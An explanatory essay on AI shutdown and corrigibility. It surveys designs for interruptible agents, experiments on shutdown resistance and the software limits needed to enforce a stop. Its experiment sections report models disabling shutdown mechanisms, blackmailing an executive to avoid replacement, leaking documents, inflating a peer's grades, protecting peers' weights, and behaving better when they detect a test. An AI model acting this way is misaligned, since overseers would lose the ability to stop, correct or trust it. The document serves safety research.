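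Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 10 for fetching a box from outside and 6 for sorting boxes indoors. The operator interrupts half of its trips outside and makes it return without a box. A trip outside then earns 5 on average, so a robot that learns from this average will stay indoors, even though nobody intended to teach it that.

Whether the robot learns this lesson depends on how it updates its estimates. A method called Sarsa values each step based on the next action the robot actually takes, including one the operator forces on it, so it values going outside at 5. Q-learning uses the best next action available. At the halfway point that is to carry on, which is worth 10, so Q-learning values going outside at 10 however often the operator intervenes. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa can be made so with a small change,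 which is to update on the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had intervened. They also showed how to make an idealised learner, too demanding for any computer to run, safely interruptible in a broad class of deterministic environments.

The theorem holds only if the learner treats an interruption as an action that somebody forced on the robot. If the operator cuts the power and the robot records only that carrying on earned nothing, even Q-learning will lower its estimate of what carrying on is worth. The robot also needs some uninterrupted trips, since it can't learn what a trip is worth if the operator stops every one. A robot that learns as if interruptions never happened has no more reason to repair a broken switch than an indifferent agent has.

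For agents built on language models, developers commonly let the current model attempt a task many times and reinforce the attempts that score well, which is closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning. If an interrupted attempt counts as a failure, training favours behaviour that avoids interruption. Discarding interrupted attempts does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a risky plan succeeds one time in ten, and the engineer stops it the other nine times because it is going badly. Once those nine attempts are discarded, the plan appears to succeed every time, so the training data reproduces the coin-toss mistake.

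### Putting shutdown first

A very large penalty for ignoring a stop command doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey, because the agent weighs the penalty by its probability. A penalty of 1,000,000 that applies with probability 0.0000001 lowers the agent's expected score by only 0.1, so the agent will accept that risk for a shortcut that adds 0.2. If it takes a million such shortcuts, and the risks are independent, the chance that it misses at least one stop command is about 10%.

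*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows that giving obedience a fixed weight can fail even when the agent is certain of the consequences. Suppose obeying a stop command is worth 50 and each unfinished task is worth 10. The agent will stop if it has four tasks left, but not if it has six. A weight that is safe for any number of tasks would have to be infinite. But if the designer adds infinity to the value of every obedient option, the agent can no longer tell better obedient options from worse ones, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 8.

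The paper's solution is to keep two separate scores. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the person's wishes about shutdown, and considers the value of the task only if they tie, so no number of tasks can outweigh a stop command. This is called a lexicographic preference because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only if the first letters match. The first score depends on what the person wants at the time, so the agent has no reason to block a shutdown she has asked for or to cause one she hasn't.

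Strict priority can also make a robot refuse ordinary tasks. The paper gives the example of a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else. It might refuse to fetch coffee by car, because driving always carries some chance of killing someone. The paper argues that shutdown is easier to handle because the command is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot.

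This is true of the command itself, but not of everything that affects whether the agent will receive and obey it. Suppose the coding agent would miss a stop command with probability 0.00000010 if it sat idle, and 0.00000011 if it fixed bugs. If it ranks plans strictly by the chance of compliance, it will sit idle. Soares and colleagues foresaw a similar problem with an agent that preserves its shutdown behaviour above all else, which could use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. The designer could tell the agent to ignore differences below some threshold, but small risks can then build up over many steps, as they did with the finite penalty.

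*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design that avoids infinities altogether. The agent has five separate scores, in descending order of weight: deferring to the human, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent combines them in an ordinary weighted sum, although Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic. The sum can still put deference first because the task score has a ceiling.

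For example, suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. These satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the mildest irreversible effect scores −0.5. The agent scores +1 on deference if it proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without asking. Acting without asking therefore loses 2 × 73 = 146. It could gain at most 84 on truthfulness, 41 on irreversible effects and 20 on the task, a total of 145, so the agent asks first.

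The agent asks first every time, even when skipping the question would serve the human better, as in the file-deletion example of Garber and colleagues. It is less reliable at keeping the switch accessible, because its score for this changes in proportion to the probability that the switch works. An action that lowers this probability by 0.0001 reduces the score by 43 × 0.0001 = 0.0043, which a small gain on the task can outweigh. In that case, the main protection is that the human has to approve the action.

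Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many rounds and create sub-agents, provided that each sub-agent inherits the same five scores. He also limits how often the agent can violate the safety conditions if it has learned the scores imperfectly. But the assumptions are very demanding. Let γ be the value of a reward one round from now, relative to the same reward today. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed

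2Mγ/(1 − γ),

where M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible contribution from the task. If w is the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, the margin for that score is at most w, while the other conditions make M greater than 4.5w. So γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/9, and γ less than 1/10.

The theorem covers only agents that value a reward one round away at less than a tenth of an immediate one. Its limit on failures also multiplies the learning errors by a factor that exceeds a billion after ten rounds. Requiring such impatience leads to the same trade-off as in Thornley's third theorem. Nayebi's results are much stronger for a single decision than for an agent that spends a day working on a database.

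### No preference between short and long runs

Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption, which the other designs mostly keep, that the agent can rank any two outcomes. His agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. For example, it prefers a ten-step trajectory in which it discovers more facts to one in which it discovers fewer, but it has no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a twenty-step one, however many facts it discovers in each.

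An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If someone is indifferent between two job offers, adding $10 to one salary will decide the matter. But someone torn between a job near her family and a more interesting one abroad will probably still be undecided after the $10. Thornley's agent likewise has no preference between discovering three facts in a short run and five in a long one, and still has none if the short run improves to four. His second theorem assumes an agent that can compare any two prospects, so it does not apply to this one.

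The agent also has to compare plans that could lead to runs of different lengths. With some further conditions on its preferences, it compares them by how well they do at each length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose blocking the stop button would make a long run more likely but leave the agent with 0.1 less, whether the run is short or long. The agent counts only the loss, so it leaves the button alone.

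But the agent has no reason to protect the button from an attacker, because doing so would also lose it 0.1 at every length and mainly change how likely each length is. In this respect, it is no better than an indifferent agent. The design also relies on the agent losing something when it interferes. If blocking the button lost it nothing, the agent would have no preference either way and might do it.

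To train this kind of agent, Thornley and his co-authors treat random choice between options as evidence that the agent prefers neither. The agent repeats the same task many times, choosing a short or a long run each time. Its reward for a run is the fraction it achieved of the maximum possible at that length. The trainers then reduce this reward once for every earlier run of the same length and adjust it for the total number of runs so far. If each repeat multiplies the reward by 0.9, a third long run in a row earns at most 0.81 before the adjustment. The agent therefore does best by varying the length unpredictably and performing well at each length.

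They tested this on simple simulated agents that collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay their shutdown. Agents with an ordinary reward settled on one length of time to run before shutdown. Those with the new reward chose between the possible lengths almost at random and still collected most of the coins available at each. The result is encouraging for the reward, but the agents learned each grid separately, so it doesn't show that the lack of preference would carry over to an unfamiliar situation, let alone to a coding agent with credentials and a deadline.

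### Making shutdown the goal

The designs so far try to stop the agent from caring too much about staying on. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get work out of it by keeping it from shutting down until it has completed enough tasks.

In one example, an AI that might learn to attack software has the goal of being shut down. Its developers lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can break cryptographic codes. Until the AI can do that, it has to work for access to the button. If it learns to break the codes, it will open the safe and shut itself down instead of harming anyone. The safe therefore acts as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

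Goldstein and Robinson also think shutdown is easier to define and to reward than human welfare. For example, developers could define it as the AI's use of computing power falling below a set level. An AI that has shut down can't keep pursuing its goal, whereas an AI that aims to make a thousand paperclips could go on using resources to check that it has made them.

Conitzer develops the idea into what he calls a shutdown safety valve. The AI's first goal is to shut down quickly and with little effect on the world, and its second is the task people want done. It works inside a deliberately weak barrier, with a simple shutdown button just outside. A second barrier, as strong as the developers can make it, surrounds both. Any ability that would worry the developers should get the AI past the first barrier and to the button before it could get past the second. Some of these abilities are social,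 so Conitzer suggests that one exit could open when the AI solves a set of puzzles about what people think and intend. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating someone. An AI that can't get out should do better by giving up after a short attempt and working on the task.

Unlike an indifferent agent, this kind of AI has a reason to keep its own route to shutdown working. But it may also have a reason to provoke its shutdown. Suppose a day of honest work gives the coding agent a 90% chance of being shut down, while deleting the shop's customer database gives it a 99% chance within a minute. The agent will delete the database, and an engineer who always responds to damage by shutting the agent down will be rewarding it for the damage.

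Goldstein and Robinson recommend a slow shutdown for such cases. The developers reduce the AI's computing power until it can no longer cause trouble or speed up its shutdown, but they don't finish shutting it down. The AI then has more to gain from doing its work. They also argue that misbehaviour by a shutdown-seeking AI gives developers a chance to improve the set-up and try again. That is reasonable for their example of an AI that produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, but less reassuring if the first provocation does serious damage.

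The AI might also leave other systems behind. Conitzer worries that it could create powerful new AIs to ensure its shutdown, or spend time reshaping the world to suit its plan. Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that has to produce paperclips to earn its shutdown and builds specialised agents to help. They expect it to make those agents safe, and probably shutdown-seeking, because a badly designed helper could get in its way just as a badly designed AI could get in ours. However, the AI needs its helpers to behave only until it has shut down, and it loses nothing if they become dangerous afterwards. Goldstein and Robinson also accept that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so it would not be corrigible in Soares and colleagues' sense.

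Conitzer sketches an informal proof that developers using his valve would never create a dangerous AI, mainly to show how much the proof has to assume. He assumes that every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker version that is already enough to reach the button. Developers must test an AI at that weaker level before they build a dangerous one, so abilities can't make a large sudden jump. The AI must press the button as soon as it can, and the developers must then stop building stronger AIs.

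The final assumption is about people, and commercial pressure works against it. A company whose agent keeps shutting itself down has an unreliable product, and the quickest fix is to strengthen the inner barrier. Conitzer points out that doing this without first studying what happened would make the safeguard pointless. He fears that developers could end up competing over who will accept more risk. He also describes a case in which the valve stays shut for years, society comes to depend on the AI, and the AI then finds a way to shut itself down. To make this less likely, he suggests exits that an AI either finds immediately or never finds. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test the development process, then deploying AIs with other goals. This would avoid the lost productivity, but the deployed AIs would not have the tripwire.

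### What training would have to instil

All of these designs specify what an agent should prefer, but developers do not write preferences directly into language models. They train a model on examples and rewards, then try to work out from its behaviour what it has learned.

Some designs can fail if the agent learns a slightly wrong value. If the coding agent learns a correction of 98 instead of 99, shutdown is worth 99 to it and continuing is worth 100. Under Thornley's first theorem, even this small preference is enough to make an agent interfere with its shutdown button when interfering has no downside for the agent. Goldstein and Robinson think training an agent to have these exact weights would be considerably harder than training it to seek shutdown.

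An agent may also learn the wrong preference about shutdown from people's choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* explains that the data have to record whether the person wanted a shutdown at the time. Otherwise, the agent learns whichever preference was more common. An agent that has mostly seen people keep their systems running will conclude that people like systems to run, and may block a shutdown for their sake.

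Such data is usually collected by asking people to choose the better of two answers, and the paper identifies another problem with this method. Someone who can't rank the two answers has to choose anyway, and may choose differently the next time. To the agent, this looks like unreliable judgement. As in the off-switch game, an agent that is sure of its own estimate then has a reason to stop deferring to that person. The paper recommends letting people say that they can't compare the answers. It also recommends building the priority of shutdown into the agent and using the data only to learn about the task.

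Current language models have no obvious place to build this in. Nayebi suggests measuring each of his scores separately. For example, the deference score could be the probability that the model produces its stop token, and the truthfulness score could come from checks against factual sources. He describes the remaining work as the standard machine-learning problem of collecting enough varied data and getting the model to generalise from it. But this may be the hardest part. Conitzer warns that a trained system can appear to pursue the right objective throughout its evaluation and not pursue it elsewhere.

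Even when the intended goal is as simple as shutting down, training can give an AI a different one. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an AI that earns a reward each time it presses a shutdown button. It may come to value pressing the button more than being shut down, and then disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing. Or it may learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down, which gives it a reason to make sure someone always turns it back on.

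Even if training succeeds, a trained limit exists only in the model's parameters, which are files on a server. Nayebi expects that in open-ended settings, adversaries could overwrite an agent's values so that its descendants don't accept shutdown. The company therefore has to protect those files from outsiders, and from the agent itself if its work gives it access to them.

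## What have AI models done when faced with shutdown?

In some experiments, language models have interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task, though some of the same models stopped every time in other experiments. The measured rates of interference range from zero to nearly 100%, and changing a sentence in the instructions can move a model from one end of that range to the other. Researchers disagree about what causes this behaviour and how much it reveals about agents doing real work.

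### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), of the nonprofit Palisade Research, report more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model typed commands on a computer to solve a series of simple maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it received a notice that its next request would shut the computer down. It could make the request and leave the series unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and carry on.

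Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had not been told to allow it. Adding that instruction to the user's message reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told that the instruction applied even if its task was unfinished. Its rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

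The highest rate of interference with shutdown that Schlatter and colleagues found despite an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97% (95% confidence interval, 96% to 98%). This is well above Grok 4's 72%, probably because of where the instruction appeared. Some trials put it in the user's message, and others in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. This is surprising, because developers generally want the system prompt to override what users write. It is also a problem for the online shop, which would naturally put a rule about stopping in its coding agent's system prompt so that the rule covered every task.

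The narrow confidence interval reflects only the number of repeated trials, not how often the same model would resist while doing other work. Thorstad objects that this is one study of one task, in which continuing would have harmed nobody. He adds that Grok 4 accounts for most of the resistance, and that the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a fair reading of the trials with a clear instruction in the user's message, but the instruction was less effective for other models too when it was moved to the system prompt.

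### Survival, an unfinished task or an unclear instruction

A model might resist shutdown because it values its own survival. It might instead treat shutdown as an obstacle to its task, like Russell's coffee machine. Or it might have two conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and misjudge which takes priority. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the experiment:

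| Change | If the model values survival | If it wants to finish the task | If its instructions are unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown comes after the task is done | It still resists | It complies | It complies |
| The prompt puts shutdown above the task | It still resists | It resists if the task outweighs the prompt | It complies |
| The model also learns that a newer one will replace it | It resists more | No further effect | No further effect |

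*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a Google DeepMind experiment that made all three changes. The researchers built their own version of Palisade's experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. The model complied immediately in 7% of runs at first, and in 84% when the prompt told it in advance to accept a shutdown. In the remaining runs, the model's written reasoning referred to finishing the task or at least saving its progress.

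The researchers then rewrote the prompt so that shutdown took precedence over every other instruction. They also explained how to comply, because the model had sometimes done nothing, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. Compliance rose to 100%, and stayed there when they told the model that the shutdown would erase it so that a newer model could replace it. Compliance was also 100% with the original wording when the shutdown came after the task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in every run of these three conditions, with 500 runs each.

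This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in these three models. As Google DeepMind accepts, it does not rule out a weak one, because a model could value survival and still put a clear instruction first. A perfect score also does not prove that the behaviour has gone, because a model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of complying 1,000 times in a row.

BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety, published a small replication that used Palisade's code and o4-mini. With Palisade's prompt, the model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs. Palisade had found 23.4%, but with so few runs the difference could be chance. With Google DeepMind's wording, the model never resisted in another 100 runs. So Google DeepMind's result probably doesn't depend on using its own version of the experiment.

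Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. Palisade's wording also worked less well when Google DeepMind tested it in its own version of the experiment. Much of the disagreement is therefore due to how each team wrote its prompt. Unclear instructions are a less convincing explanation for Grok 4, which still resisted in 2% of trials when told to put shutdown above everything else. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4.

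A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post thought that ambiguity didn't explain the models' behavior. The reader argued that the models did work out that shutdown would interfere with their goal, but gave more weight to an explicit instruction. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful step that would help an agent reach its goal, the reader added, and training on longer tasks may strengthen this kind of reasoning. One of the post's authors replied that the model reasoned only about a shutdown that would have prevented its task, and that nothing in the results pointed to a general tendency to preserve itself.

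Both accounts fit the data. Even the narrower one is a problem for anyone relying on an off switch, because an agent usually has an unfinished task when somebody wants to stop it. Google DeepMind itself considers the behaviour a real risk of accidents, since users can't be sure their instructions cover every situation an agent will meet.

### Models that learn they are about to be replaced

In *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic tested sixteen models that handled email for fictional companies. In one scenario, the model had instructions to promote American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and would replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals. Five models that Anthropic highlighted each blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of 100 runs. The range across all sixteen was much wider, with GPT-4o blackmailing him in 15% of runs and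 Llama 4 Maverick in none.

Anthropic then tested the threat to the model and the conflict over its goal separately. In one version, the model had no assigned goal and was going to be replaced by a model with the same priorities. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs, down from 96%, while GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero. With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model used blackmail. In a different scenario, the models had a guarantee that they would keep running, but the company's new direction conflicted with their goal. All sixteen models leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival in at least some runs.

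So a model can act against its operator even when nothing threatens it, and an unfinished task doesn't easily explain what Opus 4 did. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes but could not tell how much the models valued survival, reasoned badly that their survival was good for the company, or distrusted the set-up.

Instructions helped less here than in the maths experiment. Telling Opus 4 not to jeopardise human safety, use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. But these instructions only ruled out certain methods and didn't tell the model to accept its replacement, so the result doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's.

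The rates are high partly because Anthropic repeatedly revised its prompts to make two Claude models misbehave and closed off honest alternatives, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind. The company knew of no such behaviour in real use. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google DeepMind later traced such findings largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without such language, which companies almost never use, the risk fell to almost nothing. This explanation fits GPT-4.1 better than Opus 4, which had no assigned goal in the condition with the 86% rate.

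Models behave differently when they have an acceptable alternative. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on IMPRESS, a set of scenarios that contain no harmful request and always offer at least one reasonable solution. When a scenario gave models an opportunity for blackmail, they took it only 0.3% of the time.

On average, models took a harmful action, such as deceiving people or disclosing private data, in 15.8% of the scenarios about resisting shutdown or restrictions. These actions counted whether or not they would have kept the model running. The rate was the lowest for any of the five motives in the benchmark. The highest was 26.0%, for scenarios that tempted the model to take a shortcut. Chen and colleagues think the rate for shutdown is relatively low because developers have given the subject so much attention in safety training.

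### Models that protect other models

An agent can also interfere with the shutdown of a different system. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, led by Dawn Song, called this "peer preservation". As Kahn describes the experiments, one model had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held the other model's parameters. Doing the job properly would have led to the other model's shutdown. The instructions didn't mention protecting the other model or stress that the task was important.

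All seven models in the study protected their peers at significant rates, in some cases by inflating grades or disabling the shutdown mechanism. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with the peer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused the work, called the shutdown unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. Models also protected peers they had worked badly with, but to a lesser extent. Having a peer also made some models protect themselves more. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when a peer was present and 1% when it was alone.

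The unfinished-task explanation doesn't work well here, because protecting the peer meant doing the assigned job badly. Song told Kahn that her team does not know the cause. The team's possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, a genuine motive to preserve models, and safety training that has taught models too broad an idea of harm. Haiku's objections seem to fit the last explanation. The company in the scenarios was fictional, but the team also ran some scenarios in software that real companies use to build agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied its peer's parameters to another server in those runs.

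Whatever the cause, the result matters for anyone who uses one model to supervise another. If the shop asked a second model to watch its coding agent and press the stop button, the same kind of training could make the agent less likely to stop and the supervisor less likely to stop it. Running the two models on separate accounts would not prevent this common-cause failure.

### Stop requests during coding work

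Most of these experiments used models from 2025 and early 2026. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tested seven models, including several newer ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6. The researchers inserted a stop request partway through records of programming work and observed how the model responded. Each model was tested on 150 tasks or sessions, with six wordings of the request and ten positions for it, for a total of 63,000 tests across all seven models. The model could ask for a signature check to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator.

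With this check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on a second and 1.4% on a third. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on every set, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on the second. Even at 0.3%, a company that stopped its agents a hundred times a day would see a failure about every three days.

The rates were mostly higher in an earlier round without the signature check. On the second set of tasks, Qwen failed to stop in 47.5% of tests and Fable 5 in 23.0%, up from zero. Some of this may be sensible caution, because a model that obeys every unverified request will also obey forged ones. But in 77% of the failures, the model carried on with the task without refusing or asking for a delay.

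Doubts about authority don't explain all the failures with the check either. On the third set, which came from real developers' conversations, 60.8% of the failures came after a model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 confirmed one request and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. In another case, it was ordered to stop because its budget was nearly used up, and it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

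Both cases fit the unfinished-task explanation. On the first set of tasks, failures also became more common towards the end, rising from 0.3% to 1.2%, and more responses included claims that the work was nearly done. On the second set, however, failures peaked near the middle, and the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious. Biyani and colleagues caution that the stated reasons may not be the real ones. About half of the failures on the first set included no reason.

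These tests measure only how a model responds after it receives a request. An agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. The models also had no shutdown mechanism to tamper with, so the low rates don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5 would have passed Palisade's test.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was not among the seven. After its agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model stays within its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model went beyond the authorised target at a rate of 0%, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. But this evaluation tests whether a model obeys a limit, and GPT-5.6 Sol almost always stopped when Biyani and colleagues asked it to. Results on the two kinds of test can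 differ, so Astra's 0% can't be used in place of a shutdown test.

### Why the rates are not comparable

The percentages in these studies count different things:

| Study | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schlatter and colleagues | Getting past the shutdown to answer more problems | Up to 97% despite an instruction to allow it |
| Google DeepMind | Anything except immediate compliance | 93% to 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the prompt |
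| Anthropic | Blackmailing the executive | 0% to 96% with both pressures, depending on the model |
| Chen and colleagues | Taking the harmful action in a shutdown scenario | 15.8% on average |
| Berkeley and Santa Cruz, as Kahn reports | Disabling a peer's shutdown mechanism | 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash with a trusted peer |
| Biyani and colleagues | Postponing, refusing or continuing to work | 0% to 11.7% with a signature check, depending on the model and tasks |

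Google DeepMind and Palisade define failure differently, so a model that looks through some files and then shuts down fails Google DeepMind's test but passes Palisade's. Some figures are averages over many models, while others are the worst result for a single model.

The researchers also chose their situations differently. Anthropic searched for prompts that produced misbehaviour, which can show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is. Biyani and colleagues sampled existing tasks at random, which gives a better estimate for similar programming work but could easily miss a rare and serious failure. None of these rates is the probability that the shop's agent would ignore its stop button. Comparisons within a study are more informative, especially where the researchers changed only one thing, such as whether the shutdown came before or after the task ended.

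### When a model can tell that it is in a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. To test this, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether its situation was real. Over 500 runs, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of cases where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of cases where it said it was being evaluated. This suggests that tests that look artificial make models seem safer than they are.

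However, asking Opus 4 whether the situation was real seems to have changed its behaviour. It called the situation real in 21.4% of runs and an evaluation in 64.8%, and gave no verdict in the rest. Even if it had resorted to blackmail in every run without a verdict, its overall blackmail rate would have been about 30%, compared with at least 86% when it was not asked. A model's statement about whether a situation is real may also not reflect what drives its behaviour.

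In the maths experiment, some models may have got around a shutdown they would otherwise have accepted because they suspected it was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind found that in 33% of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply immediately, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. There were fewer failures when the model was told in advance to comply, but 89% of them included this reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 took harmful actions in 21.25% of scenarios when told its situation was real and 18.75% when told it was simulated. They consider this a meaningful effect, although a gap of that size could be chance in a sample of 400 scenarios.

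Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to their results, and the possible error is large. Suppose the shop's agent recognises nine tests out of ten and always stops in those, but ignores half of the stop requests it takes to be real. Testers would measure a 5% failure rate. The engineer would see a 50% failure rate in real work if the agent never mistook that work for a test.

Newer models seem to be better at telling tests from real use. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 voices awareness of being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model can often tell the difference even when it doesn't say so. The news site Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length.

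Researchers usually look for such signs in the model's written reasoning, which may be becoming less reliable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI also cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

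Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to recognise by using real developers' conversations. They asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.948 and 0.975 for two sets of standard benchmark tasks, but 0.788 for the real conversations. That was about the same as the 0.807 for a separate collection of transcripts from actual use. Without the stop request and the model's response to it, however, the average for the real conversations was only 0.43, so this exchange was itself a strong clue that the transcript came from a test. The models that made the estimates were also older than several of the tested models, which may be better at recognising tests.

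## Can software enforce limits on a system that can attack software?

Tests can't show that a model will always stop when told to, so a company also needs limits that hold if it doesn't. Most enforced limits are software, and a flaw in that software could let the agent, or somebody who has taken control of it, get past them. Software can enforce a limit well if the limit is narrow and depends on a small amount of code that the agent can't reach. Few companies run systems like that, and AI models have recently become much better at finding flaws in the systems most companies run.

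### The reference monitor

The US Air Force had a similar problem in 1972, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer and write their own programs on it. Its main defence was a barrier around the computer and everyone who used it. Anderson (1972) objected in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that a barrier does not protect against a malicious user who is already inside. Such a user can write programs that attack the operating system, the software that manages a computer's memory, files and devices. A coding agent is in the same position, because it has legitimate access and its job includes running programs.

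Anderson recommended building secure systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use a file, device or program against a list of what each user or program may do. The list can be a grid, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. In the online shop, the agent's row might allow it to read and write in the code repository and only read the test database, with no access to the customer database or the service that stops the agent.

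Anderson requires a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, to check every access attempt, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. Any program that can skip the check counts as part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard.

The monitor must be small because nobody can otherwise know that it works in every case. Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. It usually includes much more than the monitor, because the monitor relies on an operating system and a processor.

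Anderson showed how a commercial system of the time failed all three requirements. On a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the hardware suspended this check while most of the operating system was running, even when it was acting for a user. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor wouldn't have helped, because the operating system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to check completely. Testers had also broken into the system several times.

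Anderson put little trust in break-in tests even when the testers failed, because a failed break-in leaves the system's security unknown. If the shop hires experts to attack its stop button and they give up after a month, the shop still won't know whether the button is secure.

Even a perfect reference monitor would leave some problems unsolved. Anderson's version assumes that the computer has correctly identified each user, that nobody can tamper with the equipment or communication lines, and that the hardware works. If someone steals the engineer's password, a monitor that is working correctly will give the thief access to everything the engineer is allowed to use.

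Anderson thought that even the computers then in use could safely serve users who could only submit queries and not write programs, provided nobody had built a hidden way into the system. Likewise, an agent that answers customers' questions from a fixed set of database queries is much easier to limit than one that writes and runs code.

### Five places for a stop

The shop could put a stop in the model's prompt, in the program that carries out the model's requests, in the operating system underneath, or in the virtual-machine layer. That layer is the software that a cloud provider uses to divide one physical computer into several that behave like separate computers. The shop could also stop the agent through the cloud service that issues and checks credentials.

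| Place | Who can change it | What the agent can still reach after a stop | Trusted computing base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Whoever writes the instructions, though other text the model reads can also influence it | Everything its credentials open, if the model doesn't comply | The model itself, which nobody can check completely |
| Agent program | The company's developers, and the agent if it can edit this program | Scripts and servers it has already started | The program, the code libraries it uses, and everything below it |
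| Operating system | Anyone with administrative rights on the machine | Other machines, and services that accept its credentials | The core of the operating system, all programs with administrative rights, and everything below them |
| Virtual-machine layer | The cloud provider, and whoever administers the company's account | Machines outside the company's account | The layer itself, the provider's management service and the hardware |
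| Credential service | The provider, and whoever administers the company's account | Software already running, and services that don't check with it | The credential service and every service that has to enforce its decisions |

A stop instruction in the prompt is a trained limit and meets none of Anderson's requirements. The agent program does better because it can check every request the model makes. But once the program runs a script the model wrote, the script can open files and network connections without the program checking them.

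The operating system can check what the script does on that machine. However, general-purpose operating systems are now far larger than GCOS III, so they fail the size requirement by a wider margin. An agent that gains administrative rights can also change the rules.

The virtual-machine layer can halt a whole machine, including an operating system that the agent has taken over. Anderson's panel had already considered a version of this, in which a small security program gives each user a virtual machine. The layer handles only low-level operations, such as writing to a disk or sending data over a network, so it can't easily distinguish a bug fix from the deletion of the shop's order records. This makes it poor at enforcing detailed limits.

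The credential service can cut off an agent that works across many machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product that can halt one request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account by blocking credentials. MuleSoft claims the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This can be true only for services that check whether a credential is still valid, and only while the agent can't issue itself a new one.

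For the shop, the best combination is probably to revoke the agent's credentials and then halt its virtual machines. The shop should control the two from different administrators' accounts so that a single failure doesn't disable both.

### Keeping the agent away from its controls

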